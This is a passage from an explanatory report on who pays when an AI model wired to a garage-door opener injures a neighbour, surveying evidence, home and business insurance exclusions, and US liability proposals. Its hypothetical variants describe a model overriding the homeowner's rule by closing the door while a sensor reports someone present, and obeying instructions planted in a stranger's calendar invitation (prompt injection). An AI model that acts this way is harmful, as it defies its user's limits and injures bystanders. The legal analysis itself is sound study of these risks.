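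In variant (a), the provider's copy would show both the sensor reading and the model's reply. In variant (b), the platform's log would show the request, but only the opener's records or a test of that version of the plugin could show that the door received the opposite command. If the plugin controls the opener directly over the home network, the opener's maker may have no record. In variant (c), the best evidence may be a photograph of the sensor on its shelf. In variant (d), the stranger could delete the calendar invitation, but its text might survive in the message that the platform sent to the model.

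Records like these can disappear quickly. Google keeps developers' prompts for only a limited time, and Home Assistant has long deleted detailed history after about ten days by default. The neighbour's lawyer should write to the homeowner and the companies at once, asking them to preserve any records they have.

US courts can order parties to a case to hand over relevant records if the request is proportionate, and can subpoena records from companies outside the case. A judge can restrict who sees trade secrets, and can penalise a party that failed to keep electronic records once it should have expected a lawsuit. These powers extend to model providers. In 2025, a federal judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted. The EU's new product liability rules add their own disclosure orders and presumptions.

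A log can record what the model did, but showing that its mistake was a defect may require running the model again. The neighbour's expert would need the original instructions, tools and settings, and enough attempts to catch a rare error. A model that wrongly closes the door once in every 200 attempts would pass a test of 20 attempts about nine times out of ten.

By the time of the trial, the provider may have replaced the model or changed the software around it. Testing the new version would not show how the old one behaved. If the provider still has a copy of the old model, the neighbour could ask the court to order tests on it, but the software around it may be difficult to recreate.

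Nobody needs to find the faulty part of the model if the log records the error and repeated tests show that the model makes it unusually often. Singh (2026) therefore overstates the neighbour's task in *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?*, which argues that tracing a robot's harmful decision to a specific flaw takes technical skill that courts rarely have.

### What home insurance covers

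The homeowner's insurance may be the neighbour's easiest source of money. Many US insurers use standard policies drafted by the Insurance Services Office. Its main homeowners' policy, *Homeowners 3* (2021), covers damages that a member of the household owes for accidentally injuring someone, up to the limit the homeowner chose. The insurer also provides a lawyer, even if the claim is groundless.

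The liability part of the policy does not exclude accidents involving AI or hacking. It does exclude injuries that a household member expected or intended, but the stranger in variant (d) is not a household member. An insurer might invoke this exclusion in variant (c), though a homeowner who moves a sensor to stop false alarms is very unlikely to expect an injury. The exclusion for business activities would be a bigger obstacle to coverage if the homeowner ran a workshop from the garage.

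This edition of the policy is standard in roughly 40 jurisdictions, according to InsuranceXDate, while California, Florida, Texas and several others still use the 2011 edition. Insurers can change the wording, so homeowners have to check their own policy.

The policy's limit matters as much as its wording. With a $100,000 limit, the insurer could pay everything the homeowner owed under reallocation in the worked example. If the homeowner were jointly liable for $200,000, the homeowner would have to cover the other $100,000 until the suppliers contributed. The homeowner's bankruptcy would not release the insurer from what it owed.

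A separate part of the policy pays visitors' medical expenses without proof of fault. The neighbour could claim for treatment in the three years after the accident, though the limit for this cover is usually much lower.

After paying the neighbour, the insurer can take over the homeowner's right to seek money from the suppliers. The liability cap in the model provider's terms would probably limit the insurer's claim just as it would limit the homeowner's. The policy lets homeowners give up such rights in writing before an accident, so they should not lose their cover by accepting those terms.

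The plugin author may be insured too. The standard home policy does not treat volunteering as a business if the volunteer receives nothing beyond expenses, so an author who publishes a free plugin might be covered even if they have no savings. The insurer could still argue that writing software is a professional service, which the policy excludes, especially if the author is a programmer by trade. But the neighbour should ask about the author's insurance before writing off 80 per cent of the loss in variant (b).

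The homeowner's policy does not cover injuries to the homeowner or to relatives who live in the house. It also excludes claims that the homeowner should share the cost of those injuries. If the door hit the homeowner's daughter and she recovered damages from the model provider, the provider could ask the homeowner for a contribution, but the homeowner's insurer would not have to pay it.

### New AI exclusions for businesses

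Insurers have been more cautious with companies. Businesses usually buy general liability insurance for injuries to outsiders, and until recently these policies seldom mentioned AI. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. CG 40 48 removes cover only for advertising injury, so it would not affect the neighbour's claim. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies that cover a company's products and completed work.

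CG 35 08, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), uses very broad wording to remove cover for injuries "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". The definition depends on what the system can do, so a provider could not avoid the exclusion by arguing that a command to a motor isn't content.

The exclusion could also affect the opener's maker, which did not supply the model and may not know that a customer has connected one. The exclusion does not apply if the homeowner closes the door through the maker's phone app and it hits somebody, but if a model sends the same command, the maker's insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. The insurer could try this argument even in variant (b), where the model correctly sent the command to open the door.

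Insurance specialists expect disputes over the phrase. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes how a builder who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the same project. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that some insurers have filed their own definitions that include autonomous agents. It quotes one presenter who warned that such wording could exclude any loss in which AI played a role.

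It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, had found 4,078 state-level filing records by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. A filing lets an insurer use the exclusion but does not show how many customers have it. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer interviewed for the same article said no leading court case had addressed what the exclusions mean.

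Insurers have a reasonable case for caution. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that a single faulty AI system can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims, and that insurers have little past data for setting prices. A hosted model that controls doors in many homes presents this problem. Lam adds that insurers might refuse to cover some businesses if they couldn't exclude the risk. But John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

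Rosanes found no replacement cover from insurers using state-approved policies. Specialist policies exist outside that system, but they may not cover the garage accident. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes one from Testudo that covers injuries caused by "reliance on, or interaction with" AI outputs. The neighbour did not rely on the model, and being hit by a door may not count as interacting with its output. Testudo also planned not to sell the policy to AI developers and vendors at first.

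### A cyber policy or a liability policy?

Hinton reports that cyber policies customarily limit cover for bodily injury to mental anguish and emotional distress, so they would not pay for a broken wrist in variant (d), even though the accident began with an attack. The general liability insurer could also refuse to pay if its policy had the AI exclusion.

The company might then turn to technology errors insurance, which Fenwick describes as a traditional source of cover for software failures. These policies often mainly cover customers' financial losses and may exclude physical injuries. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports disputes over whether harm from AI falls under professional services or cyber cover. The disputes extend to excess policies, which pay once a main policy reaches its limit and often use the same wording.

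A company is still liable if its insurer refuses to cover the loss. OpenAI or Google could easily pay $200,000, so the exclusions matter most when the defendant is a small device maker or a local installer.

### Who is left unpaid

Even a solvent defendant may not be worth suing. In the worked example, under several-only liability, the platform owes $10,000 and the model provider owes $30,000. The lawyers and expert tests needed to prove that a hosted model was defective could easily cost more than that. The neighbour might sensibly accept the homeowner's insurance money and drop the other claims, in which case the suppliers would pay nothing.

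The neighbour is most likely to go largely unpaid in variant (b), if the volunteer has no insurance and the state uses several-only liability. Variant (d) is nearly as bad for the neighbour if the jury puts most of the blame on a stranger nobody can find. A similar shortfall could arise in variant (c) if the homeowner, who bears 90 per cent of the fault, has no insurance and little money. Health insurance might cover the hospital bill, but it wouldn't replace the neighbour's lost earnings.

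## Which rules have been proposed, and what would each one do?

Under current US law, the neighbour may collect very little in variant (b), where a volunteer's plugin reverses the door. In variant (a), where the model ignores the motion sensor, a claim against the provider may depend on whether a court considers a hosted model a product. Legislators, scholars and campaigners have proposed rules that would change some of these results. Most of the proposals concern "developers", the companies that train models. The developer of a hosted model is usually also its provider.

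### The cheapest precaution

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply has to pay for the accident, that party has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents. This works best when one party controls the danger, but in the garage example several parties can each remove part of it.

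Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a model can close the garage door in many homes, and accidents cost an average of $20 per home each year. Safety training by the model provider costs $3 per home and halves the risk, which saves $10. A check for people, built into the platform, costs $1 and halves the remaining risk, which saves another $5, so both are worthwhile. A warning light and buzzer costing $4 would also be worthwhile alone, because they would save $10. Once the other two precautions are in place, however, they save only $2.50, which is less than they cost.

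If the provider bore the whole loss, it would pay for the training, but the platform would have no financial reason to add its cheaper check. The provider could refuse to serve platforms that lack the check, but it would first have to identify them. If the homeowner bore the whole loss, neither company would have much reason to act.

### Negligence or strict liability for developers

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, wants negligence to remain the main rule for developers of general-purpose models. He points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that product liability usually depends on a sale or other commercial distribution, so it could miss a model that causes harm while its developer is using it internally, or after a thief has copied it. Negligence covers both cases. It also allows a court to consider a model's benefits to people who never pay for it.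 A developer that had to pay for every injury but could not charge for every benefit might withhold useful abilities, such as opening doors for people who can't easily do so by hand.

The neighbour would still have to prove that a company had been careless, and that company would hold most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which someone who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. In variant (a), the neighbour could rely on the message containing the word "detected" and the model's reply, and might not need an expert to run the model hundreds of times.

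Courts may already be willing to reason this way. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court could infer fault without examining the car's data.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, favours strict liability. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies legally responsible for their systems' conduct. He earlier argued that courts should treat developing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with explosives and carries strict liability. The case for this rule is that nobody yet knows how to make a model fully reliable, so even a careful developer may expose strangers to serious risk.

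Courts rarely treat activities in common use as abnormally dangerous, and closing a garage door is far less dangerous than blasting. Ryan Calo, also a law professor, told Axios that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they considered AI socially useful. A legislature could impose it by statute. Ramakrishnan's point about lost benefits would still apply, but supporters could answer that other industries also benefit people who pay nothing. If a useful technology needs help, the government can subsidise it instead of leaving injured people to bear the cost.

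The rule may also affect which risks developers investigate. Under negligence, a test showing that a model ignores motion sensors can become evidence against the company that ran it, which gives companies a reason not to test. Strict liability weakens that reason because the company pays whether or not it knew about the problem. Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule can solve this and wants regulators or independent experts to oversee how developers investigate risks before harm occurs.

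### Bills that treat the model as a product

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a template bill that state legislatures could adopt, written by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The bill would classify frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) as products even if customers only used them online, which would end the argument that ChatGPT is a service.

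The developer would count as the manufacturer unless it could prove that somebody else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration had caused the harm. Writing instructions, choosing ordinary settings and doing routine extra training would not count as substantial alterations, so the homeowner's rule about the motion sensor would not relieve the provider of responsibility.

The neighbour would still have to prove a defect, but under the bill courts would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time and whether the model had reasonable protection against prompt injection. An emergency stop that nobody could reach in practice would not be a full defence. Developers would also have to keep test results and records of their models' behaviour for at least six years. If records for the relevant period were missing, a court could assume that they would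 have supported the neighbour's case. This would help the neighbour when a provider has replaced the model before the trial.

The institute justifies this focus on developers by arguing that only they have full access to a model's design, training and test results, so they are best placed to prevent harm. That is convincing for a model's tendency to ignore sensor readings, but much less so for the garage example as a whole, where a simple check by the platform could prevent the same injury.

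The bill partly addresses this objection by making others in the chain jointly and severally liable with the developer if they helped cause the harm. A court would then divide the loss according to each party's contribution and access to information. The developer could not use its terms to make the homeowner reimburse it.

However, the shared liability could reach people the institute presumably did not have in mind. A "deployer" includes anyone who uses a frontier model, even for their own purposes. If a court found the model defective in variant (a), the homeowner might have to pay the full award even if they had not been careless.

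The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also proposed a bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. It argues that this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The bill would allow class actions and give injured people six years to sue after discovering their injury.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about an AI system, and strictly liable for a defective one. Deployers, a term that again includes ordinary users, would face the same liability only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

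A use the developer intended would be neither a modification nor misuse. The homeowner could argue that the provider offers tool calls so that customers can connect other equipment. Anthropic could reply that its usage policy allows a garage door only if a qualified person can watch and stop it, so leaving the door unwatched was misuse. The homeowner's liability might then depend on whether they knew about that condition.

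The bill could make the volunteer who wrote the plugin in variant (b) strictly liable. Its definition of an AI system includes software that facilitates actions by "algorithmic or computational methods", which could describe an ordinary plugin with no AI in it. It defines a developer as anybody who writes such software for themselves or others, with no exception for unpaid work.

If the volunteer had no money, a deployer could be liable in the volunteer's place. The homeowner appears to qualify as a deployer because they used the plugin. The neighbour might then collect the full $200,000 from the homeowner, even though the homeowner was trying to move the door out of the way. Home insurance might cover some of it. The homeowner could seek repayment from the volunteer but would recover nothing.

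Durbin and Hawley argue that AI companies often neglect safety to reach the market quickly, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, supports the bill, though its members would gain work from it.

Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that the bill would apply to new lawsuits over old injuries, which raises questions of fairness. Congress could address this by applying the bill only to future injuries, but it would have to change the bill's central definitions to protect volunteers and householders.

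The bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill in March 2026 that divides liability in much the same way, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

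The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives outlined on 19 November, is mainly a plan for supervising frontier developers. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stronger rules.

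According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule fits variant (d) well, because nobody in the house wanted the door to close. In variant (a), the provider could argue that the homeowner had asked for exactly what the model did. The neighbour would reply that the homeowner had forbidden that action while the sensor detected someone. The sponsors are still consulting experts on the text.

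Two other proposals respond to the AI hacking incidents of 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It could help the neighbour in the garage case, who is a third party. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would hold both developers and operators of AI agents liable, but only for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). This bill probably wouldn't help the neighbour even in variant (d), because the model had permission to control the door.

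Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House also favours lawsuits, but as a substitute for new safety rules. Experts told her publication that existing law may not cover rogue agents. If they are right, relying on lawsuits would still require new legislation.

### Liability for whoever runs the model

The online forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a simpler rule. Anyone who deploys a model would be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. "Deploying" means running the model, not merely using it. Anthropic would be liable for Claude's actions even when Claude ran on computers rented from Google, and a person who ran a downloaded model at home would be liable for that model's actions.

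The post argues that rules work best when they give full responsibility to the party most able to prevent the harm. That party then has to reduce the danger, and cannot escape liability just by following procedures. In variant (a), a person who closed the door after reading "detected" would have been careless, so the provider would pay. In variant (d), a person who obeyed a stranger's note would also have been careless. In variant (c), nobody at the controls had any sign of the neighbour, so the provider would not be liable.

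Several readers objected to the post's proposal to add criminal liability to civil liability. One compared AI to a dog, whose owner should pay for stitches after a bite but should not be punished as if they had bitten someone. The post's defender replied that a model is more like an employee, and that the law could be more lenient with individuals. Civil liability alone seems easier to defend, but courts would still have to decide how carefully a model ought to behave. Ramakrishnan also sees serious conceptual difficulties in holding developers liable for a model's "torts" the way employers are liable for those of their workers.

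This rule would also shift liability abruptly when the homeowner changed models. Anthropic would be responsible for a mistake made by Claude, but the homeowner would be responsible for the same mistake made by a downloaded copy of Llama, even if Meta could have trained Llama better.

Hyperdimensional, by contrast, would leave more of the division of responsibility to contracts between developers and their customers. A provider and a platform could agree that the platform will add a check for people and the provider will charge less in return. A court could not arrange this after an accident. The neighbour is not a party to that agreement, but supporters can reply that the neighbour keeps any negligence claim, so contracts would add to that claim rather than replace it.

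### Safety limits, certification and insurance

Some rules apply to the equipment whatever the model does. The EU's Machinery Regulation will do this from January 2027. In the United States, federal rules require garage-door openers to reverse the door on contact and to give a light and an alarm before closing it unattended. A volunteer's plugin can bypass that warning if it imitates the button on the garage wall, as a spare remote might.

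Independent safety limits of this kind could protect the neighbour in variants (a), (b) and (d) without a lawsuit. They make openers more expensive, and owners may disable them, as in variant (c). Old openers also stay in use for many years. These problems are reasons to design the limits well and keep liability alongside them, but weak reasons to do without limits, because a single rule for openers covers every model and plugin that might later control one.

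A legislature could instead reward companies for meeting a safety standard. According to Ramakrishnan, Matthew Scherer proposed in 2016 that developers face strict liability for AI that a specialised agency had not certified as safe, and only negligence claims for AI that it had. Developers would then have a strong reason to submit their models for testing. The agency could approve a model that later injured someone, but Scherer responds that the injured person could still sue for negligence. The institute's bill and the AI LEAD Act would protect companies less, since compliance with a standard or regulation would not by itself defeat a claim under either.

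The EU's product liability directive already gives volunteers a broad exemption from strict liability. The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 is narrower and generally protects people who volunteer for nonprofits from claims of ordinary carelessness. A contributor to Home Assistant's official code might qualify, but someone who publishes a plugin on their own probably would not. Extending the protection would encourage people to keep sharing and repairing free software. It would also remove the neighbour's best claim in variant (b), so it is hard to justify unless somebody else compensates the people whom volunteers injure.

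Compulsory insurance is one way to provide that compensation. Weil has proposed requiring developers of advanced models to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would examine the risk before release. But commercial insurers have been adding exclusions for generative AI, and if none sold the required cover, the rule would amount to a ban. Under Weil's approach, a lack of cover is a useful warning when the danger is a catastrophe, but it would be a poor reason to ban a model from a low-risk task such as closing doors.

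In 2019 Jin Yoshikawa proposed a universal social insurance scheme that would compensate people for personal injuries from AI without proof of fault and replace most lawsuits over them, Ramakrishnan reports. New Zealand has run a similar scheme for accidents of all kinds since the 1970s. It pays for treatment and up to 80 per cent of lost earnings, and the neighbour could claim without finding out why the door closed. In return, injured people generally cannot sue for compensation.

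A company that cannot be sued has less reason to prevent injuries. The scheme could charge companies more if their products injured more people, but it would then have to investigate the cause of each accident after all, at least for its own records.

### Who would pay

The table shows who would most likely have to pay the neighbour under each proposal, including through claims that existing law would still allow. In every case, the model is hosted and nobody can find the stranger.

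| Proposal | (a) Model ignores sensor | (b) Plugin reverses door | (c) User disabled sensor | (d) Stranger's invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence with a malfunction rule (Ramakrishnan) | Provider, perhaps with the platform and user | Plugin author | User | Provider or platform, if careless |
| Strict liability for developers (Weil) | Provider | Plugin author | User | Provider |
| Model as a product (Future of Life Institute) | Provider, perhaps jointly with the platform and user | Plugin author | User | The same parties as in (a), if the model was defective |
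| AI LEAD Act | Provider, if the model was defective | Plugin author, or the user instead | User | Provider, if the model was defective |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably the provider | Plugin author | User | Provider |
| Liability for whoever runs the model | Provider | Plugin author | User | Provider |
| More left to contract | Anyone careless | Plugin author | User | Anyone careless |
| Strict liability unless certified (Scherer) | Provider, but if certified only when careless | Plugin author | User | Provider, but if certified only when careless |
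| Social insurance (Yoshikawa) | The scheme | The scheme, if it covered plugins | The scheme | The scheme |

The proposals differ mostly on variants (a) and (d), where the model did something wrong. In variant (b), nearly every proposal leaves the neighbour with a claim against a volunteer who may have no money. A safety limit on the opener would have no entry in this table because it is meant to prevent the injury.

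### Open access and unpaid injuries

Many hobbyists fear that provider liability would end their access to models that can control devices. Whether providers could afford the liability depends on the accident rate, which nobody has measured. If accidents cost the invented figure of $20 per home per year, a provider could cover them by adding less than $2 a month to each subscription. If accidents were 100 times as common, the charge would be about $167 a month, which few people would pay. But accidents that common would also be a good reason to restrict the connections.

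Even if a provider could afford the liability, it might find it simpler to offer door controls only to a few approved companies than to judge thousands of home-built systems. Chamberlain has already shut out unauthorised apps without that legal pressure. A rule that rewarded specific safeguards, such as a platform's check for people, would give providers a reason to keep serving hobbyists who used those safeguards.

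Responsibility is harder to assign for downloaded models. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a change to a model is not a substantial alteration if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make the change possible. Meta could therefore remain the manufacturer of a copy of Llama that a stranger had modified, even though it could neither charge for that copy nor repair it. Some developers might respond by no longer publishing their most capable models. But a complete exemption for downloadable models would reward a company for releasing a dangerous model in a form it can't recall.

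The opposite worry is that injured people will go uncompensated without provider liability. That worry is justified in variant (a) if the homeowner has no insurance, and in variant (d) if a jury blames the stranger. Making the provider pay in those cases would also put the cost on a company that can improve the model for everyone. In variant (b), however, the provider would pay even though its model sent a correct request to open the door. Insurance for volunteers or a compensation fund would help that neighbour more, and neither would give a provider any reason to cut off the hobbyists.
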